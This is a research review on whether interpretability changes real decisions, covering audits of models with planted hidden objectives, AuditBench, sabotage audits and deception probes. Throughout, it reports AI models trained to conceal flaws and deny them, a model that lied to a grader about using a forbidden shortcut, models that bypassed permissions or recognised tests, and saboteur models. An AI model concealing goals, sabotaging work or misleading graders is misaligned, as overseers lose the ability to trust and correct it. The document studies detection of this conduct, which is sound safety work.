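Orgad, Barez and colleagues are more explicit about decisions in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026). They call interpretability work actionable if its insights inform or guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, and by "actions" they mean decisions that people would not have made otherwise. An accurate audit that confirms what the executive had already decided to do would not count as actionable.

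Orgad and colleagues measure actionability on two scales. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a remark that it "could inform safety research" to exact instructions for an intervention. Validation is how well somebody has tested whether the action helps. They place the early research on circuits low on both scales, and techniques for editing particular facts in a model's weights high on both. They don't want to discourage work that scores low, since later work often builds on it, but they want researchers to keep track of where their work stands.

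They also ask researchers to say who could act on a finding, because different people need different outputs. A developer choosing training data needs an analysis of individual examples, while an engineer debugging an application needs an explanation of its errors. A doctor needs reasons stated in clinical terms, and a policymaker or auditor needs a summary of the whole system. Current methods for finding circuits often produce findings like "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which are too vague even for the developer.

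Many projects seem to lack a decision owner. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability were flagged by at least one reviewer as insufficiently actionable. They also cite Mosbach and colleagues, who found that other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas and seldom credit them with a change to training, architecture or evaluation. Part of the reason is that a paper can be published for the novelty of its method alone, and reviewers may dismiss a practical demonstration as mere engineering.

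The other error that Orgad and colleagues emphasise is comparing interpretability methods only with one another, without a simpler baseline, which they call "grading on a curve". A new steering method can beat every earlier steering method and still be worse than prompting. The benchmark AxBench showed that prompting and fine-tuning often outperform interpretability methods at steering language models. Orgad and colleagues would therefore count only the improvement over simpler methods that do not require a deep understanding of the model. They would also check that the improvement carries over to other models and leaves unrelated abilities intact.

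Their criterion is broader than a theory of impact because they count improvements in performance as well as safety, including the influence of induction heads on newer model architectures. A finding can therefore be actionable and still increase the risk from AI, so backchaining has to start from the outcome and not only from the decision.

They also depart from their own standard when they write that alignment cannot be fully established without interpretability. They argue that alignment concerns what a model optimises for, which behaviour alone may not reveal. This is plausible, but here they do not compare interpretability with the best black-box audit.

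### Controls on random networks

An interpretability method should not find a learnt mechanism in a network that has learnt nothing. A neuroscience method famously failed this kind of check in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis ran many statistical tests, some of which were bound to come out positive by chance, and the usual procedure did not correct for this.

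*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a similar control for neural networks. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B copies of it with random weights, then calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 random copies scores as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. For most methods, this control takes little compute because it doesn't require retraining the network.

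The paper reports three trials of the control, all with probes and 100 random copies. In the first, probes read whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of the language model BERT. They did much better than guessing at every layer, but not significantly better than probes on the random copies at any layer. In the second, probes identified parts of speech, and they beat probes on the random copies only in BERT's middle layers. In the third, probes predicted the coordinates of places from their names in the small model Pythia-160m. The model's input embeddings already accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, but probes on the final layers did clearly better than probes on random layers applied to the same embeddings, so the model had learnt some geography beyond what was in the embeddings.

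A probe can be accurate on a random network because the network passes on much of the information in its input. For example, if the words of a review reveal its tone, a probe can often recover the tone from an untrained network's activations.

Using a random network as a control matters little if a probe only filters harmful requests. That probe should mainly be compared with a cheaper filter. But a researcher who claims that the model has learnt to represent harm needs the random-network control.

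Random controls can also test the scores researchers use to judge a tool. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature, then used the description to identify where in a text the feature was active. In many settings it did about as well on the random models as on the trained ones. However, features from the random models tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while those from the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. The usual scores did not capture this difference, which is closer to what people hope to find with the tool.

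In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the tool instead of the model, freezing part of each autoencoder at or near its random starting values and training the rest. The partly frozen autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, and fully trained ones scored 0.90. The respective scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on a test of whether single features match known concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model.

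The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features.

These results show that somebody could spend a long time improving the standard scores without getting closer to the features a model really uses, though sparse autoencoders may still be useful. The DeepMind team, which worked on them for much of 2024, says it would have progressed faster with proxy tasks than with such scores, which it could not connect to any North Star.

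*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes its control as a low bar, and one of its examples shows why. Suppose two components of a network each copy the input, and the network's output is on if either component is on. A circuit containing either component alone reproduces the behaviour perfectly. Either circuit would look like a convincing explanation, but a developer who removed its component to stop a dangerous behaviour would find that the behaviour continued. Switching each component on separately shows that both matter. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal the spare pathways.

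The paper exempts exploratory work from these demands, because its purpose is to produce hypotheses and not to test them.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The following invented example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, is a starting point for estimating the value of an experiment on an interpretability tool. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model would cause a loss of 100 units, and holding back a safe one would cause a loss of 10. Without a test, the expected loss is 5 units from releasing the model and 9.5 from holding it back, so the developer would release it.

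A black-box audit detects 60% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm on 5% of safe ones. If the developer holds back the model whenever there is an alarm, the expected loss is

0.05 × 0.40 × 100 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 2 + 0.475 = 2.475

The developer is right to act on an alarm, because it raises the probability of danger from 5% to about 39%, and holding back is the better choice once that probability exceeds about 9%.

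White-box access might raise detection to 80% with the same rate of false alarms.

| Policy | Loss from missed dangers | Loss from false alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a test | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Black-box audit | 2 | 0.475 | 2.475 |
| Audit with white-box access, if it helps | 1 | 0.475 | 1.475 |

White-box access would then gain 1.0, but the developer gives this only a 30% chance and expects that otherwise it would add nothing. It costs 0.3 to use either way. Using it untested therefore breaks even on average, because 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.3 = 0. A perfect experiment would tell the developer whether white-box access helps, so that it pays the 0.3 only when it does. The experiment is worth

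0.3 × (1.0 − 0.3) = 0.21

This is the most that the developer should pay for any experiment on the tool, if the result matters for one release only.

Compared with no test, the white-box audit saves 3.525 units. But the black-box audit, which the developer could have run anyway, would save 2.525 of these by itself, so a researcher who left out this baseline would overstate the tool's contribution by a factor of 3.5.

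The example also shows why the claim under test should be uncertain. If the developer were already 90% sure that white-box access helps, it would use that access without an experiment, and the experiment would be worth only 0.03. If the developer were only 5% sure, the experiment would be worth 0.035, because the result would very probably confirm the decision not to use white-box access.

Researchers can use the same numbers to work out a pass mark and write it down before the experiment. Each extra percentage point of detection saves 0.05 units, so white-box access has to add at least six points to cover its cost. A real experiment would estimate the gain in detection from models with planted flaws, and a small experiment could easily mislead. With ten flawed models, an audit that detects 60% of flaws will find eight or more about one time in six, and look as good as one that detects 80%.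 Distinguishing the two reliably would take roughly 80 flawed models for each audit. Even with that many, planted flaws are only a proxy for real ones, so any real experiment is worth less than 0.21 units.

Now suppose the developer heeds only half of the alarms, perhaps because a launch date is near. The two audits then stop 30% and 40% of dangerous models, and the gain from white-box access falls from 1.0 to 0.5. The experiment's value falls more steeply, to 0.3 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.06, because the tool still costs 0.3. If the developer heeded fewer than 30% of the alarms, the experiment would be worth nothing, since even a tool that worked would cost more than it saved. Persuading this developer to heed every alarm from its existing black-box audit would save about 1.26 units. That is more than the new tool could save even if it worked and the developer heeded every alarm.

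## Auditing a finished model before release

After training a model, a developer has to release it, hold it back or retrain it. According to the auditing theory, the model may have a flaw that ordinary tests miss, but auditors will find it before release if they can read the trace it leaves in the weights or activations. Nanda found this promising because training gives a model no feedback on the form of its internal representations, and so doesn't push the model to disguise them. Others who discussed his list in 2022 were less hopeful because they thought a model might learn to avoid incriminating thoughts. One reader compared people auditing a powerful AI to five-year-olds trying to read an adult's mind.

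### What a developer could do with the answer

Rohin Shah doubted that even a correct audit would help much. If the audit finds that the model is fine, it would have been fine without the audit. If the audit finds that the model would kill everyone, the developer holds it back, and a less careful developer releases something just as dangerous. The one way around this that Shah saw was to convince everyone else of the danger and so buy time. That would work only if people had been uncertain about the risk, the evidence persuaded most of them, and the extra time made the difference.

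One reader replied that a failed audit helps directly only if the developer can understand the mistake and fix it, because a second model trained the same way will probably have the same problem. On this view, audits are quality control for developers who already have good reason to think their methods work, which limits how much harm audits can prevent.

Another reader was more optimistic, arguing that if every major developer had auditing tools, one with a considerable lead could use that lead to try again after a failed audit. It could also warn the others that a certain way of training keeps producing unsafe models. Shah agreed, and said he had meant only that he was more excited about using the tools during training. A year later he added that he had undersold audits, because rivals have less reason to race against a developer they know audits its models deeply. Another commenter doubted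 that developers would take warnings seriously, since they might ignore anything short of a workable plan to kill many people, or train the model against the tool until the warning went away.

Shah's objection reduces the value of an audit, but an audit can be worth running even if rivals would cause most of the harm anyway. The invented developer's black-box audit cut the expected loss from dangerous models by 3 units and lost 0.475 units to false alarms. If holding a dangerous model back averts only a fraction f of the loss, because a rival causes the rest, the audit saves a net 3f − 0.475 units. It is then worth running if f is above about 0.16, which means rivals would cause less than about 84% of the harm. White-box access that raised detection to 80%, at a loss of 0.3 units, would be worth using if f were above 0.3. For lesser flaws, such as a coding assistant that fakes its test results,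 f is probably close to 1, because a rival's bad product does not harm this developer's users.

### The experiments that would tell

To test an audit, researchers need models whose flaws, if any, are already known. They can plant a flaw in a model and give the model to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. Some investigators should have white-box tools, while others have the same amount of time but only black-box tools. Some models should have no flaw, so that the test measures false alarms as well as missed flaws. The tools should also be tested on flaws that nobody planted, since planted ones may be unusually easy to find. Researchers have tried versions of each of these steps since March 2025, but have not combined them all in one experiment.

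### A planted objective and four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judgement. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents presenting all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also began to exploit errors left out of this second stage. The 52 behaviours are connected only by the belief that reward models score them highly, so the researchers concluded that the model's objective was to get high scores from reward models. They also trained it never to reveal this objective.

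Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. They had different levels of access, and three of them received a representative sample of the training data. After an open-ended investigation, each team learnt of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data succeeded. Their breakthrough was finding the few documents about reward models' errors, after which a team could read the full list or ask the model for everything it had learnt about the subject.

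The best-performing team found these documents after one researcher worked with a sparse autoencoder for 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the active features until finding one that responded to texts about reward models' errors. Anthropic later used the same sentence in a semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and found the documents equally well.

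The autoencoder did better on the harder question of why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching the training data for the recipe only returns more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe were about reward models' errors. Turning these features on and off showed that they were partly responsible for the chocolate, which is causal evidence that a search cannot provide.

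The teams' results mainly show the value of training data. The auditing game did not compare investigators with and without white-box tools, and it involved only four teams and one model. A real flaw may also not be explained by a small set of training documents. Anthropic advised against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance and wrote that the work did not show whether interpretability helps audits in practice.

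### Agents in place of people

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In July 2025 Anthropic researchers gave it to AI agents, which can start afresh each time. A single agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The researchers considered interpretability tools and semantic search key to winning. But they developed and scored the agents on the same game, which may have inflated the results.

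How much the interpretability tool helped also depended on the data it was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one whose data lacked the invented documents. This result would be expected if the autoencoder served mostly as a search engine.

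### AuditBench

A test with a single planted objective provides little evidence about flaws in general, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 target models, each a version of the open model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, another is sceptical of specific AI regulation, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

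The researchers planted each behaviour by training models either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used one of two methods to train the models to keep the behaviour secret. The first trained them to imitate answers from which a language model had removed any confession. The second, KTO, also penalised the confessing answers and worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this secrecy training, the models trained on documents revealed their behaviour in response to about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on demonstrations did so for about 9%. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

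The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each configuration was run 16 times on each model, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations.

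Secrecy training applies mainly to the model in its role as an assistant, and the black-box tools exploit this. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own, and in text completion it continues text that has no chat format. A fourth tool provides results from Petri, an automated tester that holds long conversations with the target. The researchers also built "scaffolded" versions of the first three tools, in which another model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, collects the target's responses and passes them all to the agent.

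The white-box tools were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, two kinds of steering, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion without the scaffold | 34.5–35.0% |
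| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The white-box tools' effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target. On models trained on documents, with the weaker secrecy training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations, and lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with KTO training. These differences nearly cancel out over the whole benchmark, largely because honesty steering did 13 points worse than chat alone. The other four tools must therefore have added about three points on average. The most useful were the activation oracle and a steering vector derived from prefilled confessions.

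No tool helped much with the hardest targets, the models trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. On these targets, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and the best improved on it by 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion leads because of its results on the easier targets. It found 83 to 87% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% for the rest. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own flaw will often reproduce something like them when given raw text to continue, but a model whose flaw arose by accident has not been trained on such documents.

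### Why varied prompts worked and good tools did not

A behaviour that appears only in certain contexts is easy to miss when an auditor asks only a handful of questions. The model that flatters Anthropic's researchers, for example, behaves normally until a user mentions working there. The agent rarely found this behaviour by chatting with the model, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated different users. The agent then found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

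The unscaffolded tools could have produced the same messages, but the agent rarely used them well. In two-thirds of the attempts that offered text completion, the agent never called it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The scaffold therefore helped mainly by adding persistence and variety.

The comparison between the scaffolded and white-box tools was somewhat unequal. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle returned a fixed analysis of the target's activations on 50 generic prompts, whereas the scaffolded tools could produce 100 new inputs at a time and follow hints from the agent. A hidden preference for Anthropic's staff may leave no trace in activations on prompts unrelated to Anthropic. Sheshadri and colleagues did not try a white-box tool that reads activations on the scaffold's varied prompts, which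 would be a fairer test of what access to the internals adds.

They also found that tools which revealed good evidence on their own often failed to help the agent, which they call the "tool-to-agent gap". The agent neglected useful tools and was also distracted by bad evidence. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent spent its time on these false leads. In attempts where it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those attempts it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries.

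The agent did not always guess correctly, even with good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. A tool can score well in isolation because a judge who already knows the answer will recognise such a feature as a clue, whereas the agent has to come up with the answer itself. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable.

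White-box tools helped with some targets. On one model sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder and 14 with the activation oracle. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools each reached 15. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a game by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, so the ranking of the tools may differ for other flaws.

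### Comparing a model with its earlier self

A developer, unlike AuditBench's agent, also has the model from before the last stage of training. *Model diffing* compares the two versions to find what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such methods on AuditBench. The white-box method subtracts one set of weights from the other and keeps only the dominant direction of the difference, in the hope that the planted behaviour lies along it. It did substantially better than earlier methods on models trained on documents, but stayed close to the baseline on those trained on demonstrations.

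The black-box method compares the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token and amplifies the differences, so that the output includes words the model has learnt to avoid. It performed as well as the white-box method, so access to the weights had no measured advantage over access to the output probabilities for this purpose. The black-box method also worked without the earlier version, when a model with a prompt about safety served as the reference.

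### Turning activations into sentences

The most ambitious new auditing tool is the natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026. It consists of two language models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a few short passages of text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success as

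1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8.

An explanation can score well without being true or even readable. To make the explanations readable, the researchers first train both halves on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking at a given point in a text. Some of the explanations' style, and perhaps some of their content, therefore comes from another model's guesses.

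Agents used the autoencoder to investigate a version of the model that tries to please reward models. The autoencoder's training data contained none of the invented documents. With it, agents could identify the root cause without access to the model's training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. A sparse autoencoder trained on generic data did not help. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, puts the success rate at 12 to 15%, or four to five times that of the baselines, which would make the baselines about 3%. Despite this large relative gain, at least 85% of the investigations still failed.

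Two details weaken the result as evidence for release audits. First, the researchers read activations from just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for errors in reward models. Autoencoders trained on a later layer revealed specific biases but nothing about reward models, and an auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to choose. Second, the tool did not help agents that could search only the early training data, because they found the invented documents almost immediately. A developer usually has its own training data, so for this flaw the tool should be compared with a well-aimed search of that data. The tool's advantage could be greater where no document describes the flaw.

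Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that a substantial share of the explanations' claims about the text the model was reading were false, and that this share did not fall as training went on. When the model read a passage on Korean historical records, for example, the verbaliser named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims were more reliable when they concerned general themes rather than details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no such reference for a claim that the model suspects a test or plans to mislead someone. The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation does not contain.

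### AIs that interpret other AIs

These agents also come closest to testing Nanda's sixteenth theory, in which trusted models near human level inspect more powerful ones. They show that AI investigators can run thousands of audits that no human team would have time for. They can also match people at some of the routine work. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that forms and tests hypotheses about what a sparse autoencoder's features mean. Its explanations scored 82%, compared with 84% for a simpler automated method and 58% for human experts. The two researchers suspect that the score has a ceiling, so the human explanations may be better than it suggests.

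The experiments have not tested two difficult requirements of the theory: that a weaker model can inspect a stronger one, and that the inspector is trustworthy. In the natural language autoencoder experiment, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated a version of the much older and weaker Haiku 3.5. The verbaliser may not be trustworthy, because it starts out as a copy of the model being audited. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it may still report honestly, because its training rewards it for describing activations completely. Researchers could test this by giving the audited model a motive for secrecy and checking whether the verbaliser inherits it.

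### Innocent models and flaws nobody planted

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent is not penalised for wrong guesses, so the benchmark cannot measure how often a tool would lead a developer to hold back a good model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included benign models in a blind test of Anthropic's release audit, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated tester produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, and a researcher who normally does this job had two hours to judge all five.

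The researcher classified all the models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model a probability below 50%. The automated report by itself identified only one of the three saboteurs, because it averaged the incriminating conversations of the other two with thousands of others. The researcher found the other two by reading the conversations with the most suspicious scores.

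This audit used only behaviour, and it succeeded against models that did not try to hide their aims. Saboteurs that concealed their aims, or that recognised tests, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often can, would be harder to catch. White-box tools would add more in those cases, but the study had no group of auditors with access to them. It also included only two innocent models, too few to estimate the rate of false accusations reliably.

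In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected 30 responses to each of many prompts and had a language model flag anything unexpected. An agent then edited the prompts to find the cause of the flagged behaviour. In one case, a model made a coding error, apparently because a function's parameters had misleading names. If that explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The researchers had run these edits, so they knew the effect of each one.

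Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes it saw only the transcript, and sometimes it could also consult a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder up to five times. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two target models and for predictors from three model families. The tools' output usually described both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the transcript, and the output almost never indicated that one had caused the other.

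All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws, so this result is a reason to be cautious about relying on those games. It tests auditing only indirectly, because the predictor already knew which behaviour to explain, while an auditor has to discover it. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and Karvonen and colleagues note that more sophisticated misbehaviour may have clearer internal representations.

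### What the tools have done for real releases

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release in 2026. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native speaker of English. This led the auditors to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

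In another case, the auditors rigged a calculator to give Opus 4.6 a wrong answer. The model ignored it and reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and was not planning to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of its features supported the finding that it had worked out the answer in advance. For Mythos Preview, the auditors examined a training transcript in which the model used a forbidden programming shortcut and added a line claiming it had not. The explanations described the line as an attempt to mislead the grader.

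The tool also gave the auditors reason to be cautious about good results. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected one. But the measure is crude. On a blackmail test, it detected suspicion less often than the model wrote about it, probably because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each transcript.

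The finding about language bears most directly on a developer's choices, because it identified faulty data that the developer could correct before training again. An auditor who had noticed the Russian answers might also have found the data by searching for mismatched languages. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report no case in which Anthropic held back or delayed a model because of what the tool showed. The tool's documented contribution to these two releases was to explain behaviour that the auditors had mostly seen already.

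Such explanations can still affect a release by making bad behaviour look harmless. Karvonen and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system cards, the test reports it publishes with its models. A reading of a model's activations suggested that the model had viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have respected the permissions had it viewed bypassing them as illegitimate, and in the researchers' experiment, the tools did not help with predictions of that kind. They add that most case studies in system cards do not show what an auditor would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, neither the developer nor its readers can tell how much the tool contributed.

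### The experiment still missing

Nobody has yet published a test of whether white-box evidence improves release decisions. A developer could build one into its normal audits. Two groups of auditors would get equal time with each model, but only one group would have white-box tools. Both groups would audit the real candidates and a set of decoys, some with planted flaws that they had learnt to hide and some with no planted flaws. The executive who decides on the release would read the black-box report, write down whether to release, hold or retrain the model, and then read the white-box report and decide again.

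The decoys would show how often the second report changed a wrong decision to a right one, and how often it did the reverse. Telling a detection rate of 60% from one of 80% would take roughly 80 decoys per group, so AuditBench's 56 models, which share 14 behaviours, would be too few. Nobody knows the right decision for the real candidates in advance, but the developer could record which concerns came only from white-box evidence and check them against the model's later behaviour in use.

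To answer Shah, the test would also have to include the repair. Whenever the executive chose to retrain a decoy, the developer would try to remove the flaw using only what the auditors had reported, and new auditors would then examine the result with tools not used in the repair. If the flaw usually survived, the developer could respond to a failed audit only by holding the model back, and the audit's value would depend on what rivals did next.

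## Detecting deception from a model's internals

After releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether to trust, block or investigate particular outputs. Lies are hard to detect from the text alone, because a sophisticated deceiver can write whatever its overseers want to read. Faking its internal computations seems much harder. Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, calls this reasoning simple and compelling, and says he once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He has since concluded that no current method will make superintelligent systems reliably safe, but that interpretability can still add some protection.

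### What "detecting deception" can mean

One claim is that a tool that reads a model's internals can catch a lie as the model tells it. To test this, researchers need a mix of honest statements and statements the model believes to be false. They should count how many lies the tool catches and how many honest statements it flags, and compare the results with those of a monitor that only reads the text.

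A stronger claim is that a tool can detect a disposition to deceive in a model while the model is behaving honestly. Testing this requires pairs of models rather than a collection of labelled lies. In each pair, one model would deceive in some situation and the other would not, and the tool has to tell them apart on inputs where both behave alike.

Proving that a model has no disposition to deceive is harder still, because the proof depends on how often the tool misses deceptive models. The experiment requires many deceptive models, built by people trying to make them hard to catch, and some reason to think that a real deceiver would be no harder to catch than these.

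*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) similarly distinguishes a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector can serve as one auditing tool among many, though it may respond to something that merely tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it can support claims such as that there is at least a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a particular goal. Only catching a lie as it happens bears directly on a single output, while the other claims matter mainly for deciding whether to deploy the model.

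### Probes trained on lies

Much of the optimism about lie detection comes from a linear probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built in 2025. They paired simple factual statements with prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive, and trained the probe on the resulting activations. The probe averages its scores over a new answer's tokens and compares the average with a threshold meant to flag only 1% of ordinary chat answers.

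*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 for the probe on Llama 3.3 70B. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, so guessing gives 0.5. The paper also notes that the probe partly responds to text about deception, even when nobody is deceiving, and that the deception in the tests was visible in the transcript or the written reasoning, where a text monitor could have found it.

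Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole answers. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

Later in 2025, Kretschmar and colleagues published Liars' Bench, which contains lies induced by prompts and lies trained into models. According to Cooney and colleagues, this type of probe performed near chance in many of the benchmark's settings. So did a detector that follows a suspected lie with 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and checks the probabilities of the model's answers for a pattern that indicates lying.

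Cooney and colleagues suspected that some of the models in such tests were not lying. A model fine-tuned to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may have learnt to give that answer automatically. They therefore trained 13 models to reason openly about a hidden behaviour and then deny it. One model writes in its reasoning that the user is female and uses feminine forms when it translates her sentence into French. When she asks directly, it replies that it has no information about her gender.

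They tried both older detectors on these models, along with a new probe that reads the activations as the model answers whether it has just lied. For comparison, they used about 5,000 trivia answers given under prompts to be honest or to lie. The table below gives median results, where balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers classified as honest.

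| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The older probe's balanced accuracy on trained lies was hardly better than guessing, although its AUROC was 0.75. Its scores therefore still carried some information about lying, but the threshold had been set on ordinary chat and was in the wrong place.

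The training data explains some failures of this kind. In most collections of true and false statements, the true answer is also the more likely one and the one that follows instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests that separate these properties. In one, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer comes in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones, so a probe that has learnt to recognise instruction-following will rate the wrong answer as true. Each of eight earlier probes failed at least one of three such tests. Many also failed to flag falsehoods that models stated while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. A new linear probe, trained partly on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three.

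*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a more extreme failure. Probes trained only on compliant contexts had an AUROC near zero in deceptive ones, which means they ranked nearly every pair of positive and negative examples in the wrong order. Probes trained on both kinds of context reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the same layer, so information about the truth was still present there.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest attempt to improve the training data. Its dataset contains 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, in which the context shows whether the model's last statement is false. About three-quarters of them add a follow-up question, such as whether the model answered accurately, and an honest or dishonest reply to an existing conversation. The researchers also trained larger probes that combine information from many tokens and six layers.

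They tested these probes on agents that were doing a user's task while secretly pursuing another. After each action they inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "no" and "yes". The best probe's AUROC was 0.987 in one collection of environments and 0.980 in another. The best monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning reached 0.977 and 0.976. The probe's advantage was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. On the largest Qwen3.5 model, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than a monitor running on Kimi K3, another large model, and used far less computation.

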